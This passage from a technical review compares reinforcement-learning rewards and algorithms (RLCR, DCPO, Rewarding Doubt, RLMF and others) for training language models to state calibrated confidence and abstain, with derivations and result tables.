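Rewards that pass the test can still differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence and underconfidence. RLCR penalises both equally, since a report that is off by 0.2 lowers the expected reward by 0.04 whether it is too high or too low. Tan and colleagues order a set of safe rewards by how heavily they penalise overconfidence, from least to most. The table shows how much expected reward a model loses under several of them by stating 40% or 80% instead of 60% on question B.

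| Reward, from overconfident to underconfident | Loss from stating 40% | Loss from stating 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.043 | 0.065 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.038 | 0.077 |

In the Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k families of rewards, a larger k moves the reward further towards its family's end of the scale. The Brier-log hybrid gives a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It penalises overstating confidence on B by 0.2 about twice as much as understating it by the same amount.

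A model that learned p exactly would report the same confidence under every reward in the table except the first. The choice of reward matters because real models learn p imperfectly. Across three small Qwen and Gemma models, average confidence relative to accuracy mostly followed the predicted order. Training for correctness alone left the models most overconfident. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format.

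The hybrid looks attractive where overconfidence is dangerous, but a reward that removes the incentive to fail can still be harder to learn from. In one experiment, on DeepMath, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got 33% of the easy problems right with the hybrid, compared with 51% under RLCR and 53% under correctness alone. Tan and colleagues describe the accuracies of the safe rewards as largely similar to that of correctness alone, which is true of the other combinations but not of this one.

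### Averaging over thresholds

Rewards for abstention and rewards for stated confidence look like separate approaches, but RLCR can be derived from a three-way reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, start with a reward for a chosen answer threshold t:

- a right answer earns 1
- a wrong answer earns −1
- abstaining earns 2t − 1

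Answering has an expected reward of 2p − 1, which is higher than the reward for abstaining exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.5, this reward scheme is the same as TruthRL's.

Now let the model state its confidence c, and let a program give the answer if c is at least t and abstain otherwise. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the program answers for the thresholds from 0 to c and abstains for those from c to 1. The part of the average that comes from abstaining is

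∫ (2t − 1) dt, from c to 1 = c − c²

Answering contributes +c if the answer is right and −c if it is wrong. The average rewards are therefore

- right: c + (c − c²) = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²
- wrong: −c + (c − c²) = −c²

These are exactly the RLCR rewards, so training with RLCR is equivalent to scoring each response at every threshold, while TruthRL trains for a single threshold. An accurate confidence estimate lets a developer choose the threshold after training.

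The result depends on how the three-way reward is scaled. The version used earlier gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Averaging it equally over thresholds produces the Brier-log hybrid, which gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. This hybrid punishes overconfidence more heavily because the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as t approaches 1.

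Tan and colleagues prove more generally that every reward that passes the weak form of their test is a weighted average of three-way rewards over thresholds, plus constants for right and wrong answers. Choosing a confidence reward therefore amounts to choosing a weight for each threshold. On the scale where abstaining earns 0, RLCR gives threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t), and the hybrid gives all thresholds the same weight.

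Wu and colleagues turned to stated confidence after a method that put the threshold in the prompt failed. They also tried giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which produces a reward based on the log score, with confidences kept away from both extremes. At the lowest allowed confidence, right and wrong answers both earn 0, so this version also doesn't reward deliberate failure.

### RLCR in practice

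Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They left both relevant paragraphs in a third of the questions, removed one in another third, and removed both in the rest, so the model had good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence estimate. They used GRPO but omitted the division by the standard deviation and the KL penalty.

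They compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR and with several ways of adding a confidence estimate to the RLVR model. The strongest of these was a classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model that read the question and response and predicted whether the answer was right. They trained one version with log loss and another with the Brier score. A linear probe, which needs less compute, made the same prediction from the RLVR model's internal state. The test questions came from HotpotQA, with both relevant paragraphs present. The last three columns show average results on six other benchmarks covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and science.

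| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, answer's token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLVR, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
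| RLVR, log-loss classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLVR, Brier classifier | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost the same accuracy as RLVR. The RLVR model had an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE equal to its error rate, as would a model that always stated 100% confidence. When asked who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018, both models gave the wrong name. The RLVR model stated 100% confidence, while the RLCR model stated 25% after noting that the person it had named was not well known in the field.

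On HotpotQA, RLCR's advantage over the classifiers was small. The token probability of the RLVR model's answer had a slightly higher AUROC than RLCR, so a developer with some graded answers could rescale that probability and get comparable results there. RLCR had a clearer advantage on the other benchmarks, where its AUROC was 0.68 and no alternative exceeded 0.60. RLCR also needs only one model.

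RLCR made the model's confidence on HotpotQA well calibrated, but its AUROC of 0.69 still limits abstention, because the confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. At about that AUROC, the model simulated by Yona and colleagues had to give up half its right answers.

The average ECE of 0.21 on the other datasets includes both overconfidence and underconfidence. On SimpleQA, the model got 12% right and had an ECE of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, it got 91% right and had an ECE of 0.30, which must come mostly from underconfidence. If nearly all the SimpleQA error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was roughly 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. The model adjusted its confidence to the new questions, but by far too little. A developer should therefore check calibration on the kind of questions the model will be asked before applying a confidence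 threshold.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113. The shorter version may be good enough when computation is limited.

Two other starting models gave weaker results. ECE on HotpotQA was 0.38 under RLVR and 0.09 under RLCR with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, and 0.36 and 0.23 with Qwen3-8B. Confidence was better calibrated on average under RLCR, but it was still poor at identifying wrong answers, with an AUROC of only 0.58 for both models.

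Damani and colleagues also compared RLCR with a three-way reward that gave 0.5 for abstaining. The model trained with the three-way reward had an ECE of 0.31 on HotpotQA, but they measured this by telling it never to abstain and asking it to state its confidence, which it had not learned to do. The comparison shows that abstention training doesn't automatically produce well-calibrated probabilities, but not which method makes better decisions about when to abstain.

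### The cost of a supervised warm-up

In a separate experiment on 15,000 mathematics problems, the model trained with RLCR tended to write generic analyses of its uncertainty, so Damani and colleagues tried a supervised warm-up before RL. They had DeepSeek-R1 write a step-by-step check of the base model's solution to each of 500 problems, then fine-tuned the model on the results. The table shows averages over three mathematics tests and, in the last three columns, over five benchmarks from other subjects.

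| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated confidence | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| RLVR, log-loss classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| RLVR, Brier classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| RLCR with warm-up | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

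Without the warm-up, RLCR matched the classifiers' ECE in mathematics but was clearly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The warm-up closed that gap and gave the best calibration in other subjects, but it lowered accuracy there by about 7 points compared with plain RLCR.

The drop in accuracy, which at first looked like forgetting, came mostly from a habit the model learned in mathematics training. Damani and colleagues read the responses and found that the model often identified the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. A line in the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy from 43.8% to 49.8%, close to plain RLCR, although ECE worsened from 0.18 to 0.21. A more varied set of training questions might have prevented the habit.

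### Rewarding only the confidence

Another way to prevent deliberate failure is to fix the answer before the reward applies. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) has the model answer first and then state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward is the log score, and training updates only the confidence tokens. This makes it safe to use a scoring rule that would be unsafe for training whole responses, because the model can't increase its reward by changing its answer.

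The log score is undefined when the model states certainty and is wrong, so they moved confidences of 0 and 10 slightly inwards before scoring them. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PPO on TriviaQA and compared it with the original model, agreement among repeated samples, and a trained probe.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, before training | 63.1% | 0.346 | 0.586 |
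| Agreement among samples | 62.2% | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Trained probe | 59.3% | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 63.1% | 0.023 | 0.859 |

Before training, the model's confidence was barely informative. After training, it separated right and wrong answers better than repeated sampling did, and it added only a few tokens per answer. The probe had a slightly lower ECE. PPO-M and PPO-C, the reward-model corrections described earlier, had ECEs of 0.33 and 0.36 in the same comparison, about the same as no training. These results support scoring confidence against an answer key when one exists.

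The method also worked on four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, raising AUROC to between 0.86 and 0.91. Calibration varied more, with an ECE of 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B but 0.15 for Qwen2.5-3B. The probe had a lower ECE than the method on all four models.

Transfer to new subjects was again uneven. For the model trained on TriviaQA, ECE on medical exam questions fell from 0.45 to 0.11 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, ECE stayed at about 0.29 while AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Bani-Harouni and colleagues take this result as evidence that ECE alone is a poor measure. Training made the model's confidence on that dataset better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, but a user who read it as the probability of being correct would be misled about as badly as before.

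Damani and colleagues adapted the idea to a reasoning model. They started from their finished RLVR model, used the Brier score, and updated only the analysis and confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, far below the results on TriviaQA. They suggest that RLVR may leave a model poorly placed to learn confidence, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other. The comparison can't show whether either explanation is right, because the two experiments also differ in model, questions and scoring rule.

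### A small model compared with larger ones

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with the RLCR reward, using PPO on competition mathematics problems. Their main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems with whole-number answers. They also prompted several leading models of 2025 to state a confidence, without training them for it. The calibration error in the table is a version of ECE that uses a smooth curve instead of separate groups.

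| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness reward | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| Qwen3-4B, RLCR reward | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness reward, PPO critic | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.431 | 0.699 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 |

The RLCR reward sharply reduced overconfidence without lowering accuracy. The small model's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than GPT-5's did, although GPT-5 solved many more problems. Wu and colleagues consider AUROC a fair way to compare strong and weak models because it doesn't depend directly on accuracy. But it does depend on how much p, the model's chance of answering correctly, varies between questions. If a small model solves some problems almost every time and others almost never, its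 errors are easier to identify than those of a model that solves most problems only some of the time.

The PPO critic, the separate network that supplies PPO's baseline, was a strong alternative and had the lowest calibration error of any method on BeyondAIME. It learns by reducing the squared error of its reward predictions, much like training on the Brier score. When the reward is right-or-wrong, its prediction at the end of a response estimates p. A developer who already trains with PPO can keep the critic to get useful confidence estimates, although it must run alongside the model after deployment.

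Wu and colleagues also had the model give a confidence for each step of its final solution. Training data showed only whether the final answer was right, so they had to combine the step confidences into one number. Multiplying them lets the model overstate its confidence in each step. Ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%, which may be about right for a wrong solution even though the model rated every step as likely to be correct. Using the lowest step confidence instead pushes the model to identify the weakest step. With GPT-5 judging each step, this raised AUROC to 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the product and 0.62 before training.

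Wu and colleagues tested transfer by giving the mathematics-trained models the factual questions in SimpleQA. The RLCR reward reduced the calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46 and raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70, while the critic's calibration error was 0.67. They describe the result as on par with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and conclude that calibration is a transferable skill. The calibration error is close to Gemini's 0.45, but Grok 4's was lower, at 0.31.

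The absolute numbers are also poor. The model got only 6% of the questions right, so a calibration error of 0.46 implies an average stated confidence of around 50%. With a threshold of 0.5, it answered correctly or withheld a wrong answer on 54% of the questions. On the other 46%, it gave a wrong answer or withheld a right one. Since it had right answers to only 6% of the questions, it must have given wrong answers to at least 40%.

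## Training the confidence estimate without losing accuracy

By Damani and colleagues' theorem, the RLCR reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states its true probability of being correct, p, so calibration should not reduce accuracy at the optimum. Ma and colleagues argue that it does reduce accuracy during training, because training for accuracy and training for calibration push the model's parameters in conflicting directions. Lee and Lee (2026) made similar comparisons in *RL-ARC* while testing their own reward. The table shows accuracy after training with a right-or-wrong reward and with RLCR.

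| Experiment | Algorithm | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | PPO | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | PPO | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, five mathematics tests | GRPO | 60.4% | 56.5% |
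| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-14B, same tests | GRPO | 64.3% | 59.8% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B, six mathematics tests | GRPO | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, same tests | GRPO | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, same tests | GRPO | 59.5% | 52.1% |

Accuracy falls in some experiments but not in others. Half of the accuracy gap for Ma and colleagues' Qwen3-8B comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The gap also depends on the prompt. Their GRPO model scored 60.4% on a plain prompt but 57.4%, less than a point above RLCR, when also prompted to state its confidence.

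### The gradient-conflict argument

Suppose a model gets question B right 60% of the time but states 92% confidence on its right answers and 87% on its wrong ones, for an average of 90%. Making right answers more common slightly raises average confidence, because the model states higher confidence on them. Calibration requires average confidence to fall, so the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict.

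Ma and colleagues measure this by how well the two gradients align. If the calibration loss is the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, their formula becomes

alignment = −2 × (average confidence − accuracy) × covariance of confidence and correctness

The covariance is 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.92 − 0.87) = 0.012, so the alignment is −2 × 0.3 × 0.012, or about −0.007. A negative value means a small step towards one goal moves the model away from the other.

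The proof assumes that the model is overconfident on the question and that its confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Both are common after RLVR. The formula also requires that training can adjust the probability of each response independently, which is only roughly true of a real network.

The proof also makes the harder-to-accept assumption that accuracy is fixed inside the calibration loss, although raising accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. Including that effect means subtracting the variance of correctness, 0.24 here, from the covariance. The alignment becomes −2 × 0.3 × (0.012 − 0.24), or about +0.14. With a squared gap, the alignment can never be negative for an overconfident model, because the covariance can't exceed the variance.

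RLCR does not hold accuracy fixed either. The reward is always at least 0 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one, so the expected update on any single question favours right answers. The proof therefore applies to methods that lower confidence towards a fixed target, but it doesn't explain why RLCR lost accuracy.

Liu, Wang and Xu (2025), in *C²GSPG*, reach the opposite conclusion, that accuracy and calibration never conflict under a right-or-wrong reward. Their method (which Ma and colleagues write as CCGSPG) measures confidence by the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. An extra term in the objective pushes this confidence towards 1 for right responses and 0 for wrong ones. The ordinary policy update also makes right responses more probable and wrong ones less probable, so it always moves confidence in the same direction as the extra term.

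The two proofs are compatible because they define calibration differently. Ma and colleagues compare averages over all responses to a question, while C²GSPG gives each response its own target. With graded rewards, C²GSPG's policy update and calibration term may no longer agree. For example, if a response earns 0.5 when the group's mean is 0.3 and its confidence is 0.8, the policy update raises its probability and the calibration term lowers it. C²GSPG reduces such conflicts by rescaling the rewards and limiting the calibration term.

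A more basic problem is that C²GSPG measures confidence by the geometric mean probability the model gives its own tokens. For the model to express 20% confidence on question C, that mean would have to be 0.2, and it is rarely that low in fluent text. In Ma and colleagues' tests on AIME 2025, C²GSPG had an ECE of 0.457, barely below ordinary GRPO's 0.469.

### Why a harmless optimum can still be costly to reach

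The theorem describes the best possible policy, whereas Ma and colleagues compared models after about 120 training steps. During training, RLCR changes how strongly each question affects the model. At the same stated confidence c, a right answer earns 2c more than a wrong one, which is 1.8 points at 90% confidence but only 0.4 at 20%, compared with 1 under the ordinary reward. A model that has learned to state low confidence on hard problems therefore gets a weaker signal for solving them.

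Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes that weakness but adds noise. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, four with 10% confidence and four with 20%. Under a right-or-wrong reward, this group would have no effect. Under RLCR, the rewards are −0.01 and −0.04, and after division the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if half the answers had been correct. RLCR applies these advantages to every token, so the update reinforces whatever reasoning happened to come before the lower confidence.

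This may help explain the pattern in the table, since the experiments that lost little or no accuracy include some that used PPO and some that used GRPO without the division. The experiments also differ in their models, questions and length of training, so the pattern is only suggestive. A developer who sees RLCR lose accuracy could try removing the division before adopting a more complicated method.

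### DCPO: separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues' method, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), uses separate rewards for the answer and the confidence. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. A mask ensures that the reasoning and answer tokens receive an advantage based only on correctness, and the confidence tokens receive one based only on calibration. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also apply their confidence reward only to the confidence tokens, but DCPO trains the reasoning and answer at the same time as the confidence.

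The confidence reward is

−|c − target|, where target = λ × group success rate + (1 − λ) × outcome

Here λ is a mixing weight, not the error penalty, and the outcome is 1 or 0 for that response. The group's success rate is a less noisy estimate of p than a single outcome. For question B, the standard deviation is 0.49 for a single outcome and 0.17 for the average of eight. But the success rate is the same for every response to a question, so training on it alone can't teach the model to distinguish a good attempt from a bad one. The default of λ = 0.5 combines the two.

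The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over the five mathematics tests.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, token probability | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| C²GSPG | 57.6% | 0.230 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate updates | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO improves on RLCR mainly in accuracy, since their calibration is similar. With Qwen3-14B, DCPO also had higher average accuracy (64.5% against 59.8%) and a similar ECE (0.135 against 0.140). On three programming tests, DCPO and GRPO both reached about 51% accuracy, while RLCR reached 48%. The last row of the table is the most direct evidence for separating the updates, because only that part of the method changes there.

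Ma and colleagues' theorem about DCPO assumes a proper scoring rule, but the reward uses absolute error, which is not one. On B the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. If the model can't tell which it has given, stating 80% minimises the expected absolute error, because the higher target occurs 60% of the time. On C the same reasoning gives 10%. Squared error would give the true values, 60% and 20%, so it seems a better choice for anyone adapting the method.

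Using only the group's success rate would also give the true values in theory, but it worked poorly, with an ECE of 0.209. Predicting the average success rate on training problems apparently did not teach the model to recognise when a new problem was too hard. Using only the individual outcomes gave an ECE of 0.138 and reduced accuracy to 58.7%.

### Why GRPO can make an honest forecast overconfident

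Dividing by the standard deviation can also distort the confidence estimate directly. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict chance events, using the log score as the reward. In their simplest experiment, each of 20 categories of question had a fixed but unknown probability of a "yes". GRPO drove the predictions to 1% for every category whose true probability was below one half and to 99% for every category above it.

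They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given property of a cell. The outcomes came from real experiments, and the test used genes not in the training data. RLOO in the table is an algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others in its group.

| Algorithm | Simulated events, ECE | Gene experiments, ECE | Gene experiments, AUROC |
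|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

All four algorithms predicted the more likely outcome equally well, with an accuracy of about 75% on the simulated events and 67% to 68% on the gene experiments, so the fault would not have been visible from accuracy alone.

An event with a 70% chance shows how it arises. Suppose half the predictions in a group are 70% and half are 90%. The whole group is scored against the same outcome:

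- If the event happens, the 90% prediction earns 0.25 more.
- If it doesn't, the 90% prediction earns 1.10 less.

On average, the 90% prediction gets a reward of 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.10, or about −0.15, relative to the honest prediction. But each group contains only two reward values, so after division its advantages are always +1 and −1, and the rare large losses count no more than the frequent small gains. The same cancellation erases the error penalty. The 90% prediction therefore has an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training makes it more common.

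Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation fixes this, because the expected advantage is then proportional to the true advantage. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for the Brier score, although they trained models only with the log score.

In RLCR, a group of responses can contain both right and wrong answers, which changes the calculation. The bias applies in full when every response contains the same answer, either because the model always answers that question the same way or because a developer fixed the answer before training the confidence. In those cases, PPO, RLOO or GRPO without the division is safer.

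### Targets from repeated answers

A right-or-wrong label reveals little about p, since a single wrong answer is consistent with a p of 0.1 or 0.8. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, instead give the model a numerical target for each question. They sample several answers, convert each to a vector representing its meaning, and compute an entropy from how similar the vectors are. The entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two unrelated meanings.

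The researchers fit an S-shaped curve to a set of graded answers, a method known as Platt scaling, to convert each entropy into an estimated chance of being wrong. They then use GRPO to train the model to state that number, and treat any prediction within 0.05 of the target as fully correct. The answers stay fixed during training, which changes only a small set of added weights. If a developer switches these weights on only after the model has answered, accuracy can't fall.

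They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on factual questions and also tested it on GSM8K.

| Method | Factual ECE | Factual AUROC | GSM8K ECE | GSM8K AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with reasoning | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Entropy target | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The entropy target improved calibration but not discrimination. The comparison may also be unfair to the Brier reward. With the answer fixed, all the predictions in a group share one outcome, and ordinary GRPO produces overconfidence in that situation. The entropy target, by contrast, is a known number, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not change which prediction is best. A Brier baseline without that division would show how much of the improvement in calibration comes from the entropy target.

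Like agreement, entropy gives high confidence to errors that the model repeats. Platt scaling corrects the average relationship between entropy and error, but it can't identify which questions the model consistently gets wrong.

### Confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee have the model state two confidences, one in its reasoning (r) and one in its answer (c). Their reward starts from RLCR and subtracts a penalty:

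- for a right answer, a weight times (c − r)²
- for a wrong answer, a weight times r²

The aim is to make the model consider flaws in its reasoning before it states its confidence in the answer. No label shows whether the reasoning is sound, so r is also trained on the final outcome.

| Model and reward | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
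|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, right-or-wrong | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, right-or-wrong | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

RL-ARC recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR lost on Qwen2.5-7B, and it was better calibrated on unfamiliar subjects. But the penalty also changes which stated confidence earns the most reward. If both weights equal w, that confidence is p / (1 + w × p(1 − p)), which is below p for an uncertain answer. On B it is 0.59 when w is 0.1 and 0.48 when w is 1.

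Some of the improvement in ECE may therefore come from a general push towards lower confidence, which helps a model that is overconfident on new subjects. Qwen2.5-7B fits this explanation, because its ECE elsewhere improved while its AUROC did not. An ablation is also consistent with it, since the penalty on wrong answers alone gave an ECE of 0.15, while the term for right answers alone gave 0.21, slightly worse than RLCR. For Qwen3-8B, however, AUROC also rose, from 0.76 to 0.83 in mathematics, so the second confidence seems to have added some information there.

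### Several answers with probabilities

A single confidence score shows how likely an answer is to be wrong but not what the alternatives are. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) trains a model to list several distinct answers, each with its own probability. In one example, the model reads a patient's symptoms and gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. The reward is the number of right answers in the list minus the average Brier score of the listed probabilities.

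On medical diagnosis, where several conditions can count as correct, a Qwen3-8B model trained to give three answers at a time listed 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a model trained with RLCR. The lists also used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But the first diagnosis on the list was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On programming problems, the accuracy of the first answer improved from 27% to 48%.

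The method produced poorly calibrated probabilities on HotpotQA questions with missing evidence. These questions have one right answer, and the model's three guesses included it less than 30% of the time. The three probabilities should therefore have added up to less than 30% on average, but the model tended to make them add up to 100%. Puri and colleagues found that training did not overcome this tendency. The ECE of the model's first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model.

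For abstention, the unassigned probability is the most useful part of the list because it is the chance that none of the answers is right. If a model always distributes the full 100% among its answers, its estimate of that chance is always zero. An explicit "none of these" entry might help, though the experiments did not include one.

### Confidence for each sentence or claim

A long answer can contain nine correct sentences and one with an invented date, so a single confidence score for the whole answer is of limited use. Training a model to give a confidence score for each sentence requires a target for each one, and few datasets label individual sentences as right or wrong.

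In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) use the model's own consistency as the target for its stated confidence. They compare each sentence with other sampled responses and reward the model when its stated confidence matches the level of agreement. They call this faithful calibration. Unlike calibration in the usual sense, it does not depend on whether the claim is true, so a model that repeats a false claim in 80% of its samples is faithful when it states 80% confidence in it.

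Their method, RLMF, adds a second judgement. After responding, the model predicts what share of its sentence confidences are close to the measured agreement. Its accuracy on this prediction is

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If a response is more faithful than the group's average, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. For example, if 80% of the confidences are close and the model predicted 50%, Z is 0.91 and the multiplier is 1.91. The method keeps separate rewards for correctness and ordinary calibration, and omits the division by the standard deviation.

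On a faithfulness score from 0 to 1, averaged over ten datasets, Qwen3-8B scored 0.54 before training, 0.51 after ordinary RL with the same rewards, and 0.83 with RLMF. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.60, 0.77 and 0.84. The multiplier is never below 1, so RLMF also gives faithfulness more weight overall. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of that extra weight from the effect of the model's self-judgement.

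Greater faithfulness did not always make the model's confidence a better predictor of whether its answers were correct. For Llama, the Brier score of agreement against correctness, where lower is better, was 0.20 after ordinary RL and 0.26 after RLMF. For Qwen, it improved from 0.26 to 0.19. A developer who wants a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong should therefore check correctness separately.

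The choice of training questions affected accuracy more than the reward did. Liu and colleagues prompted each model to rate how well its expressed confidence matched its internal confidence, then trained on the 2,000 questions with the highest and lowest ratings. After this training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 57%, close to its original 55%. When they chose the training questions at random, accuracy fell to 23%, although faithfulness still rose to 0.76.

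Wu and colleagues use only the correctness of the final answer to train the step confidences described earlier, because the RLCR reward applies to the product or minimum of those confidences. The model also writes a short explanation of any doubt about a step, and after training an interface can highlight the doubtful steps. Replacing those steps with "I don't know" would make the solution hard to follow, because later steps depend on earlier ones.

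The final outcome can teach the model how low its combined confidence should be, but not which step should have the low confidence. Suppose a three-step solution has a 50% chance of being right because the second step may be wrong. Confidences of 100%, 50% and 100% get the same reward as 50%, 100% and 100% under both the minimum rule and the product rule. The model therefore has to rely on what it already knows to assign the low confidence to the right step.

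The results suggest that the model has some of this knowledge. On BeyondAIME, training with the minimum reduced the calibration error for individual claims from 0.456 to 0.258, compared with 0.311 for the product. For whole responses, the minimum had a slightly lower AUROC than the product, at 0.863 compared with 0.883. Both versions solved about 38% of the problems, compared with 36% under a right-or-wrong reward.

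The AUROC for individual claims, which reached 0.79 with the minimum, probably overstates how well the model locates errors. Wrong claims tend to cluster in wrong solutions, so a model could score above 0.5 by giving every step in a doubtful solution the same low confidence. A stricter test would compare right and wrong claims within the same solution.

The PPO critic worked well for whole responses but was unsuitable for individual claims. It predicts whether the final answer will be right, given the text so far. Wu and colleagues found that its value fell when the model identified a contradiction, but not at the earlier step that caused it. Highlighting the text where the value drops would therefore often mark the sentence that exposes an error instead of the error itself.

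## Who decides when to abstain: the model, the user or a filter

Even with a good estimate of p, the probability that an answer is correct, someone has to set the threshold for answering. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do, which the user often knows better than the developer. The user can state the required confidence in the prompt, and the model can answer or abstain accordingly. Alternatively, the model can output its confidence and a simple rule can apply the threshold, or a separate scorer can check the answers of a model that never abstains and withhold the doubtful ones.

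### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues proposed a prompt that tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t. The prompt justifies this threshold by stating that a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, a right answer scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. Training one model on many values of t should let each user choose a threshold.

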